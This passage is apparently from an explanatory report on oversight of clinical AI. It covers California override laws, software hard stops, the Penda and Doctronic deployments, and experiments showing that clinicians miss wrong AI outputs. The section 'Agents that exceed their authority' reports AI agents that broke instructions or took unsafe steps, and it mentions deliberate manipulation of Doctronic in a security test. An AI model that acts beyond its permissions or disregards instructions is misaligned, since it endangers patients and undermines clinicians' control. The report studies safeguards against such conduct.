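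AB 1979 also became weaker. According to California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), the April version required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on a tool's output and that a licensed professional "exercises" independent judgement when approving one. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that legislators first changed "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise", then required only "reasonable steps" and dropped the "solely" clause. That clause was gone by the 2 July version, on which the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) recorded a neutral position.

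The signed text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires a facility to take reasonable steps so that clinicians can use their judgement, a change that popular descriptions of the law miss. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that the bill would require a doctor or nurse to have the final say, and Holland & Knight use much the same words as a heading. Under the signed text, a doctor who approves a dozen AI-prepared orders in four seconds is able to use their judgement but does not. The facility might still be at fault if it gives the doctor no time to read the orders, but the law does not specify whether "reasonable steps" include enough time.

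The other half of AB 1979 is firmer. A facility may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. This stops a hospital from replacing a nurse with a healthcare assistant who follows instructions on a screen. AB 1979 exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement. It is debatable whether an ambient scribe's summary qualifies, since Britain's Royal College of Physicians has argued that choosing what to include requires judgement.

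AB 1979 relies on professional licensing boards for enforcement. The boards can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. The law gives nurses no complaint procedure of their own if a manager punishes them for disagreeing with a tool.

Nurses may get some help from SB 947, also signed by Newsom, which covers hospitals and other employers from July 2027. Holland & Knight explain that an employer cannot discipline or dismiss a worker based on software output alone, and that a person must corroborate the output with other evidence. A hospital therefore could not dismiss a nurse just because a dashboard gave them a poor score for following alerts. This rule would not protect a nurse whose manager personally objected to their overrides, because the manager would not need to rely on the dashboard.

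### The veto and the opponents' case

According to Holland & Knight, Newsom objected to AB 2575 because he considered the "solely" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. The bill's drafters had tried to deal with the concern about expertise. The final text required the commissioner to decide why the employer acted, but not to rule on whether the worker's care was good enough.

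The two questions are hard to separate in practice. Suppose a hospital says it disciplined a nurse for failing to assess a patient, and the nurse says the real reason was that she overrode an alert. To decide who is right, the commissioner would probably need to know what a competent nurse would have done. Labour officials often have to work out an employer's motive, but they would need clinical advice here.

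Newsom's objections do not explain why he rejected the liability clause. Azra Bihorac points out in *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) that he did not discuss the clause in his veto message. Labour officials would not have had to apply it, because it concerned lawsuits.

Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies had opposed the legislation on wider grounds. According to KALW, they complained that AB 1979 defines AI too broadly and could cover tools that are widely used and already regulated. The complaint has some merit, because both bills cover systems that "infer" from their input how to generate outputs. An early warning score that adds up fixed points probably falls outside that definition, but it is less clear whether the definition covers the automatic reading that an ECG machine prints, which hospitals have used for decades. A hospital's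 lawyers may treat every doubtful tool as covered, which would take up time that staff could spend on riskier tools.

Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed a third bill, SB 903, which would have restricted AI in psychotherapy. Bihorac reports that Newsom objected to requiring a professional's direct approval for routine screening results. A nurse who must approve every questionnaire score can easily start clicking "approve" without checking, which protects nobody.

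Another fair concern is that AB 2575 would have duplicated existing rules. Nurses already have a professional duty to use their judgement, and the law already restricts unlicensed practice. The bill would have added another forum, so a single override could have led to a complaint to the Labor Commissioner, a nursing board investigation and a malpractice suit. The commissioner's finding would not have settled the other two.

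The objection that matters most for patients is that nurses will sometimes override correct alerts. Suppose a deterioration tool gives 100 alerts in a month, and 20 of those patients are getting worse. If nurses override 50 alerts and four of those were correct, four patients get help late. The hospital has to be able to ask why, retrain staff and occasionally discipline someone. If each of these steps might lead to a complaint of retaliation, managers may stop reviewing overrides, and the hospital would lose one of its best sources of information about the tool and its nurses.

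### How far the unions can answer

Reding has replied publicly that nurses catch errors every day and that California already trusts them enough to license them. This is a good reason to let nurses disagree with software, but it does not help the four patients in the example.

AB 2575 would have kept the duty to meet the standard of care, so a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who dismissed an alert without looking at the patient. But it could not have disciplined a nurse solely for overriding an alert if the nurse had examined the patient, reasonably concluded that the alert was wrong and acted within their scope of practice. A careful incident review would make the same distinction. The bill's protection for relying on an output would also have helped nurses who followed a tool that turned out to be wrong.

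Legislators had already made concessions on the breadth of the definitions. The June version of AB 2575 covered outputs used to inform decisions about the "provision, timing, or course" of care. The final version covered AI systems that aid decisions about timing, diagnosis or treatment, and left out appointment reminders and similar tools. A broad definition also does less harm in a ban on retaliation than in a law that creates paperwork. If the ban had covered ECG machines, the only effect on hospitals would have been that they could not punish a nurse for disagreeing with a printout.

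The objection that the bill duplicates existing law is weak when applied to the liability clause. California law already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it does not specifically bar them from arguing that a nurse should have stopped the system. In a fact sheet on the bill, the California Nurses Association (2026) wanted to stop defendants from using a human worker "in the loop" as a defence by itself. This would have given developers and hospitals more reason to fix a bad tool instead of relying on a nurse to catch its mistakes.

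The opponents' case is strongest on enforcement and weakest on the principle that nurses should be able to disagree without fear. A revised bill could require the commissioner to take advice from the nursing board, and could protect a nurse when the override was a substantial reason for the punishment, even if not the only one. Holland & Knight say Newsom praised the aims of both vetoed bills and urged the legislature to revisit them. The unions were not especially bitter about the result. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they won seven of the nine AI bills they had backed, and that Reding called it "a historic day in California".

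### Other laws and union contracts

The US Senate also has a bill on the subject, the Right to Override Act (S. 2997), and Illinois has another, HB 4804. A federal law would matter most to nurses in states without protection, and to hospital chains that would otherwise face different rules in each state. Holland & Knight note that President Trump has voiced concerns about state-by-state regulation of AI.

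Washington, like Oregon, has a law that reserves nursing titles for humans. These laws keep companies from selling a chatbot as a "nurse", which could mislead patients about who is advising them. They do not help a nurse who disagrees with an AI tool sold under another name.

Nurses can also seek protection through their contracts. KALW reported on 3 September that members of the California Nurses Association had that week picketed hospitals run by Kaiser, a large American health system, over its use of AI. A union contract can ban punishment for overrides without a new law. Many American contracts already require a fair reason for discipline and let the union take a dispute to an independent arbitrator. The arbitrator may know no more about medicine than the Labor Commissioner, but the two sides can agree on one who does. A contract can also require the employer to consult nurses before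 it introduces a tool, or to provide enough staff to check the tool's outputs. The main limitation of a contract is that it covers only the staff it names at one employer.

### The insulin dose with a right to override

Suppose the woman with the chest infection is in a California hospital, where the doctor has accepted an AI recommendation of 34 units of insulin instead of 24. At 10 pm the nurse thinks 34 is too large an increase from 20.

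The nurse should hold the dose and phone the doctor, as nursing practice already requires. A right to override does not let the nurse give 24 units instead, because choosing a dose is outside the nurse's scope of practice unless a standing order allows it. The right matters if a manager later reprimands the nurse for rejecting the recommendation, because AB 2575 would have allowed a complaint to the Labor Commissioner. A nurse who knew that beforehand might be more willing to phone the doctor.

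Even then, the nurse's protection would have been uncertain, because the ban covered overriding "the output of a clinical decision support system". Once the doctor had signed for 34 units, the hospital could have argued that the nurse was refusing a doctor's order. A nurse who gives an injection usually receives AI advice after someone else has accepted it, so a future bill would need to cover orders that adopt an AI recommendation.

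If the nurse gave 34 units and the patient came to harm, the liability clause would have stopped the hospital and the developer from arguing that the nurse's failure to override relieved them of liability. Without the clause, they can make that argument, though a court may reject it.

A right to override does not help a nurse who has not noticed an error. Two nurses who believe an app that misreads the insulin pen will see no reason to object. The same is true when an agent changes the dose under a nurse's login, although AB 1979 may forbid that if the agent acts independently. The right also would not have given the nurse more time. If the doctor takes 40 minutes to call back and six other patients are waiting for their medicines, the nurse will be under pressure to give the 34 units, even if the law prohibits retaliation.

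## The view that limits should be built into the software

A right to override helps only if the nurse notices a problem and has time to object. A fourth view is that the software should enforce the rules itself, so that safety depends less on anyone's attention at the end of a shift. On this view, a tool that performs a narrow task well could also do that task alone within set limits, or check staff decisions.

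### Why a written rule may not be enough

A policy that tells staff to read every AI draft depends on every nurse following it every time, including a nurse on a third night shift with 12 patients. A limit in the ordering software applies in the same way at any hour. The MHRA likewise prefers safe design to warnings.

The case for built-in limits is stronger when the software is compared with ordinary practice. Patients often see tired clinicians, and a tool that makes mistakes looks less dangerous beside them than beside well-rested ones. If the person who approves the tool's output usually does so without checking it, the approval adds delay and a signature but little protection.

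### Software that blocks an action

A hard stop prevents staff from continuing until they meet a condition, whereas they can dismiss an ordinary alert. A dose limit is a hard stop when the software refuses any order above a set amount. Role-based ordering rights restrict each login to the orders its holder may place, so a student nurse can open the drug chart but cannot sign a prescription.

Suppose the hospital in the insulin example requires a second prescriber to approve any rise of more than 20% in a long-acting dose. The change from 20 to 24 units is a rise of exactly 20%, so it doesn't need a second approval. The mistaken recommendation of 34 units is a 70% rise, so the software blocks it even if the doctor has accepted it and nobody on the ward suspects an error.

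The same rule misses other errors. If an agent queues the new order without cancelling the old one, each order is within the limit but the patient is still due 44 units. The hospital would need another rule that adds up all active insulin orders. Neither rule helps if the nurse sets the pen to 42, because the order is correct.

Restricting ordering rights is a good way to address the problem of an agent working under a nurse's login. The hospital can give the agent its own login that lets it prepare orders but not submit them. The agent then cannot change a dose, whatever it concludes from a patient's glucose readings.

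Hard stops can also get in the way of good care. A patient who starts steroids for a chest condition may need much more insulin within a day, so the dose limit needs an emergency override, such as a colleague's approval with a written reason. If staff use the override every night, it becomes routine and stops working as a check. When the software requires a recent glucose reading, a nurse in a hurry may make up a plausible number.

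### AI that checks the clinician

Software can review a clinician's decision and leave the final choice to the clinician. The largest study of this arrangement, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), comes from OpenAI and Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. It evaluated AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The users were clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised year of practice.

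AI Consult reviews the record whenever a clinician finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the drugs. A green response means no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician may open. A red response signals a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but may leave the decision unchanged. An earlier version required clinicians to request feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

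Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool from January to April 2025. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of them. The main results come from the seven weeks after a month of familiarisation:

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
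|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The software did not produce these useful gains alone. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alert. Penda then improved the software's reliability, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

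There are reasons for caution about the size of the effect. OpenAI funded the study and selected the raters, and employees of both organisations helped write it. Pairs of raters agreed only moderately better than chance on whether a visit contained an error. The raters judged written records, and the tool encouraged longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The median visit was also longer, at 16.4 minutes against 13.0.

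A green response was also weak reassurance. When the tool's last response on treatment was green, the raters still found a treatment error in about a third of visits. A clinic that skipped other checks after a green response would miss many of these errors.

The researchers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. In one case, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after the model produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. The clinician may not have seen them, because the software did not display red alerts reliably at the time.

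Better records did not lead to a measurable benefit for patients. About eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients responded.

A later randomised trial in the same network, mostly by researchers outside Penda, tested outcomes more directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate suggested fewer failures with the tool, but it was also compatible with no effect or a slight increase. Records improved again, and reviewers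 linked no serious adverse event to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

The trial also suggests what might happen if the software made its advice compulsory. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed 20% of them, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

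Those figures support a firmer stop, because clinicians did not follow a lot of good advice. But the experts rated 42 of the 1,000 alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If clinicians had been forced to obey every red alert, they would have had to follow bad advice about once in every 24. Requiring a written reason for refusal would be a more sensible compromise, provided somebody reads the reasons.

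### AI that acts alone

Utah's pilot with Doctronic, a system that renews routine prescriptions, is meant to remove the doctor from most individual decisions. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as it keeps to the contract.

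The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. The list has about 190 drugs for chronic conditions, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that it includes psychiatric drugs and birth control. The list excludes controlled drugs, treatments for pain and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and all injected drugs. The system may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

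Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a system that asks patients to confirm they are in Utah, checks their prescription history and asks clinical questions. It is designed to send suitable renewals straight to the pharmacy and refer uncertain cases to a doctor. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from AI and can refer any of them to a Doctronic doctor licensed in Utah, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company.

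In the first phase, doctors review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, but accounts of what follows differ. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the system would act alone after 250 reviewed prescriptions in each class of drug. Healthesystems describes a first phase of 250 patients, followed by retrospective review for the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

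Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The system declined to recommend renewal in the other 28%, and doctors considered 31% of the clinical referrals overly cautious.

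The 97% figure is based on a lenient standard, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approves it. The doctors worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and reviewers who can see a recommendation may lean towards it. Utah has started an independent review. Doctronic's earlier claim of 99.2% agreement is even less relevant because it came from the company's own review of 500 urgent care cases, not renewals.

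The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that after about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also mentions an outside security test that found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and pointed to hard stops that keep the system from dispensing controlled drugs.

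About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor reviewed every renewal. The results therefore cannot show how safely the AI tool acts alone, but they do suggest that this part of the task is fairly predictable.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every refill. That answers the concern about immediate danger but not the one about later phases. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

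### Cases that nobody wrote a rule for

A written limit works only for situations that its designers anticipated. Penda learned this from an older system of fixed decision trees, introduced in 2019. Together with other improvements, the system raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But it covered only some common conditions, and serious weaknesses remained in history-taking, diagnosis and patient management.

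Defenders of built-in limits can reply that the software does not have to foresee every case if it stops and calls a person whenever a case falls outside the rules. This is a good answer for prescription renewals, where a few hours' delay seldom matters, but it is less convincing on a ward at night, where a doctor may take 40 minutes to phone back.

Caution also has drawbacks, so somebody will want to loosen the limits. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors judged some referrals too cautious. The change may be right, but it relaxes a safety limit, so it needs the same scrutiny as a new tool.

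### Staff who can no longer take over

If the software usually makes the decision, staff may lose the skill to make it without the software. Agweyu and colleagues raise this risk themselves and want research on designs that keep clinicians reasoning. A nurse who has not assessed a patient against a protocol for two years is poorly prepared to do so when a system failure requires it.

The Penda study offers some evidence in the other direction. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but hardly changed among those who could not. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned to write records in a way that avoids red alerts. Neither explanation shows how they would perform after a year with the tool switched off.

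The risk of clinicians losing skill probably depends on how they share the work with the software. Clinicians who decide first and then receive criticism keep practising, whereas those who receive only the difficult referrals from an automated system see fewer ordinary cases. Hospitals could regularly have staff do the task without the software, much as they hold fire drills.

### Agents that exceed their authority

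An AI agent may exceed its assigned scope. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some AI agents completed their tasks while violating instructions or taking unsafe steps. Ordinary accuracy scores do not capture such failures.

The best response is to put the limit outside the model, for example by giving the agent a login that cannot submit orders, because an instruction such as "do not submit orders" works only if the agent complies. Someone must still set the permissions correctly. In the Kenyan trial, logins were supposed to keep the control group from using AI Consult, but a configuration error temporarily gave some of the group access, and the researchers recorded 45 violations before staff corrected it. Permissions also do not prevent bad decisions about allowed actions, so an agent with the right to renew a drug can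 still renew it for the wrong patient.

People who work with health AI say that most agents already have little freedom. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, researchers and clinicians in the United States between August and December 2025. They describe agentic AI in healthcare as "tightly bounded assistance" that leaves judgement to humans. For example, one tool cuts the time to program a brain stimulator from 15 minutes to five, but a clinician reviews the settings before they take effect.

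The interviews show what these practitioners had seen, mostly before the Utah pilot began, and only one of the 20 was a nurse practitioner. Practice elsewhere is less cautious. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software may classify a chest X-ray and trigger the next step without a clinician's review. Places with few radiologists have a strong reason to accept this, but Brown and Yamoah still want every such system to have a built-in human override.

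### A protocol that software could run

Most nursing protocols assume a reader who can fill gaps with common sense. Before software could carry one out, its owners would have to make the inclusion criteria, the exclusions and the stop rules explicit, and name a person who answers for it. A patient group direction already has most of this structure:

| Element | In a patient group direction | What software would need |
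|---|---|---|
| Inclusion criteria | The nurse establishes that the patient meets every one. | A recorded value for each criterion, with a limit on how old it may be |
| Exclusions | The nurse asks the patient and checks the record. | A rule that missing information stops the process, so a blank allergy field never counts as "no allergies" |
| Stop rules | The nurse withholds the drug and seeks advice. | Set values or events that halt the process and call someone, with a second contact if nobody answers |
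| Named owner | A doctor and a pharmacist sign the content, and the organisation authorises it. | A named clinician who approves every change, reviews the results and can switch it off |

The protocol for low blood sugar shows how much would still be left to the nurse. Software can recognise a reading below 4 mmol/L, start a 15-minute timer and call for help if the second reading is still low. It cannot tell from the reading whether the patient is awake and able to swallow. If it assumed so because nothing in the record indicated otherwise, it could direct someone to give a drowsy patient a drink she might choke on.

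The Utah pilot has a similar gap. Drug Topics (2026) reports the objection that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while a pharmacist can. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses a related problem, whether the system should need access to the patient's existing health record. A record would help, but a blood pressure reading from last year would not show that the drug is working now.

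A patient group direction authorises named professionals, who can refuse to give a drug to a patient who meets every criterion but looks unwell, whereas software refuses only for reasons it can detect. The nurse also may not delegate the assessment, so an English hospital could not simply add an AI agent to the list of authorised staff. The hospital would probably need a change in the law, much as Utah needed a waiver.

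A machine-run protocol should also expire sooner. A direction can last up to three years because a nurse's training changes slowly, but a supplier can replace an AI model within hours. Approval should therefore lapse whenever the model changes significantly, even if the clinical content stays the same.

Neither arrangement would cover the woman's 24 units of insulin, because insulin is unsuitable for a patient group direction and Doctronic excluded injectables. On an English ward, software could still block an excessive dose or prompt the doctor to reconsider, but the doctor would have to authorise any new dose.

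## Do reviewers catch wrong AI outputs?

Software can block an excessive dose, but a person still accepts or rejects most AI outputs in hospitals. The four views disagree first about how much protection this review gives. Clinician review can be the main safeguard if reviewers catch nearly every wrong output. If they miss many, the organisation or the software has to do more, and nurses' right to override an output helps little when they don't notice that it is wrong.

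Five recent experiments tested this by giving clinicians AI outputs that the researchers knew were wrong. Two mainly involved nurses or nursing students. Older evidence from real wards covers how well nurses check one another.

### Why people accept a wrong answer

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) quotes an older description of automation bias, in which people use the machine "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". Instead of checking a patient's breathing, skin colour and readings over the shift as usual, a nurse affected by this bias looks at the label "low risk" and moves on. The bias can lead people to act on bad advice or to overlook a sick patient because no alert sounded.

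Several habits of thought can lead reviewers to miss errors. People tend to shift their judgement towards the first answer they see, and then notice the evidence that fits it. They also pay less attention when errors are rare. A tool that is right 99 times in 100 gives its reviewer little practice at disagreeing, so its remaining errors may be harder to catch than those of a less accurate tool.

Even a conscientious nurse can read every word of a draft and still judge it by whether it sounds plausible instead of checking it against the patient, which is safer.

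### What nurses did

In the largest experiment on deterioration predictions, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten historical patient cases (*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*). Most of the students were undergraduates, and the task simulated monitoring patients from a distance (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). Participants saw vital signs and laboratory results on a screen and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good assessors gave high scores to patients heading for an emergency and low scores to the rest.

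Participants assessed cases under four conditions: without AI, with a percentage predicting the need for emergency care, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an article by the same three researchers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

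The fall can exceed 100% because the baseline is how well participants told emergencies from other patients without AI. Suppose that unaided nurses rate their concern 3 points higher for an emergency patient than for a stable one. A fall of 100% means that they rate both patients the same, and with any larger fall they are more concerned about the stable patient.

The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses without AI found easy. A human reviewer ought to be most useful in these cases, yet participants followed the misleading prediction there too. The researchers' later analysis suggested that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and the researchers do not blame lack of effort.

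The experiment is limited as evidence about ward nurses because only 12 participants held a licence and nobody could walk over and look at the patient. The percentages also describe the algorithm at its best and worst, so they do not show how much harm or good it would do over an ordinary month.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 registered nurses and nine physicians a simpler choice, to accept or reject an AI's advice. Each participant read 21 vignettes (short written cases), each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the advice had been correct and won or lost ten points.

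The reviewers accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. Overall, they made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Participants also rated their trust in each recommendation before they learned whether it was correct. On a seven-point scale, they trusted the wrong ones about 0.8 of a point less. As a group, they were more wary of the bad advice, but often not enough to reject it. Hospitals often survey staff about how far they trust a tool, but low trust in a survey does not mean that staff will reject the tool's mistakes.

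The 50% figure may not apply to nurses in general. Participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody verified that they were nurses or physicians. The cases called for primary care diagnoses, which many nurses do not make. No comparison group judged the cases without AI, so some participants might have made the same mistakes unaided. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding those answers raises the share of wrong advice accepted to 52%.

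The task was probably easier than real work because the AI was wrong more than half the time and participants received feedback after every case, which gave them good reason to become suspicious. They still accepted some of the wrong advice in every case that contained it.

Kücking and colleagues ran an experiment with a task closer to nursing. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, reports that 223 physicians and nurses judged wounds for maceration, a softening of the skin by moisture. Correct AI advice raised the odds of a correct judgement about tenfold, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy. Morey and colleagues found effects in the same direction, but Kücking's participants had trained for the task.

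### What doctors did

Doctors who reviewed AI-drafted text missed even more errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 physicians missed each error, and the average physician missed two thirds of them. One physician corrected all four.

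*Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, from Medical Economics, lists the four errors. Two were a misspelt drug name and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two were more dangerous. One reply missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and another treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, as a stomach bug. Only five physicians caught the ketoacidosis error.

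Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited a draft but left the error in it. A hospital that checks its logs for edits would count those physicians as careful reviewers.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The sample was small, and the patients were not the physicians' own. Physicians also make mistakes when they write replies from scratch, and the experiment did not measure how many.

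The most encouraging result comes from intensive care. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, which the researchers had made unsafe for two of the six patients. Finally, the physicians decided whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it.

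The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The researchers also report a figure of 92%, which includes cases where physicians let the dose stand but asked for a senior opinion. Including these cases is reasonable, because a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the dose, but the 92% figure measures something different.

The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so part of their success came from general wariness. Rejecting a "safe" dose was not always a mistake, because experts disagree about the best doses in sepsis.

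The simulation made it easier for reviewers to catch unsafe advice. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues accept that this could exaggerate how often physicians would stop such advice. The physicians were under no time pressure. Each had examined the patient and chosen a dose before seeing the AI's, and knew the tool was untested in live use. They were also asked directly about stopping it, which seldom happens on a busy ward.

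Schlicker and colleagues tested whether people notice when an AI tool starts to fail, which is different from catching one bad recommendation. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants read that the system was 96% accurate, then used its advice to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Its actual accuracy fell in steps, from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

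In the last ten recordings, where all the advice was wrong, the participants classified 58% correctly, down from 81% at the start. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, the number rose to 18.

Most participants missed an unusually obvious failure, in which the tool gave the wrong answer ten times in a row and the pictures they saw no longer matched the sounds. However, the whole decline took place within one session, and they had no patient to examine or other test results to consult. On a ward, later tests might expose the errors within a day or two.

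The table roughly compares how many wrong outputs reviewers let through in four of the experiments. Morey and colleagues measured degrees of concern, so their results do not fit in it.

| Study | Reviewers | Wrong outputs shown | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 physicians | 11 of 21 | 50% | 16% |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 | About 67% | Not applicable (reviewers edited drafts) |
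| Festor and colleagues | 38 physicians | 2 of 6 | 17%, or 8% if asking for senior help counts as a catch | 29% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last ten recordings | 30 physicians, 18 final-year students | 10 of 10 | 42% | None to reject |

### When one nurse checks another

People also miss errors when no AI is involved, so human review of AI outputs should be compared with the checks that hospitals already have. Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2020). They distinguished independent double checks from "primed" ones, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other.

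Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed one for 94% of them, a rate an auditor would consider excellent. But only 36 checks, 1% of the required total, were independent, and almost all the others were primed.

The primed checks made no detectable difference to errors. Where policy required a check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check than without one, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. The 36 independent checks were too few to show whether checking independently reduces errors.

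For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to double-check, and they did so for about a quarter. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they checked, and the potential harm was also lower. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check has a specific doubt, so the colleague looks properly. The nurses who chose to check may also have been more careful in other ways. An observational study cannot separate these explanations.

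Other research leaves the question open. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, identified 13 studies, ten of them observational, and their quality varied considerably. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, still recommends independent checks, in which the second nurse works from the original order and finishes before hearing what the first one found. This advice is sensible, but it is based mainly on the reasoning that two people who work separately seldom make the same mistake.

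*Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation, shows what staff can miss without AI. Nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians prepared an opioid dose in a setting with planted errors. About 40% missed that the name on the wristband did not match the record, and 45% missed a documented allergy. When they had to double-check, they typically completed one of the seven items. Miss rates of around 40% therefore also occur without AI.

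### What a second reviewer adds

In an example with invented figures, an AI tool writes 1,000 drafts and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. A reviewer who misses 40% of the wrong drafts lets 20 through.

The hospital then adds a second reviewer with the same miss rate. If that person works independently, they catch 12 of the remaining errors and eight get through. If they have seen the first reviewer's answer and therefore miss 80% of the remaining errors, they catch four and 16 get through. They read the same number of drafts in both cases. A double check in the Sydney hospital took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. At that rate, catching four errors would take a lot of staff time.

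Eight is also optimistic, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose that half of the 50 errors are easy, with a miss rate of 10%, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 70%. The average is still 40%, so the first reviewer again misses 20. But most of those 20 are hard errors, and a second reviewer working independently will miss most of them too. About 12 or 13 errors remain instead of eight. The child with ketoacidosis is an example of a hard error, because if three in four physicians miss it, a second physician will probably miss it as well.

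The experiments suggest how many of the 50 wrong drafts a single reviewer might miss: about eight or nine at the intensive care physicians' rate, 25 at the rate in Choudhury and colleagues' study, and 33 at the primary care physicians' rate. These comparisons are rough because the tasks and errors differed.

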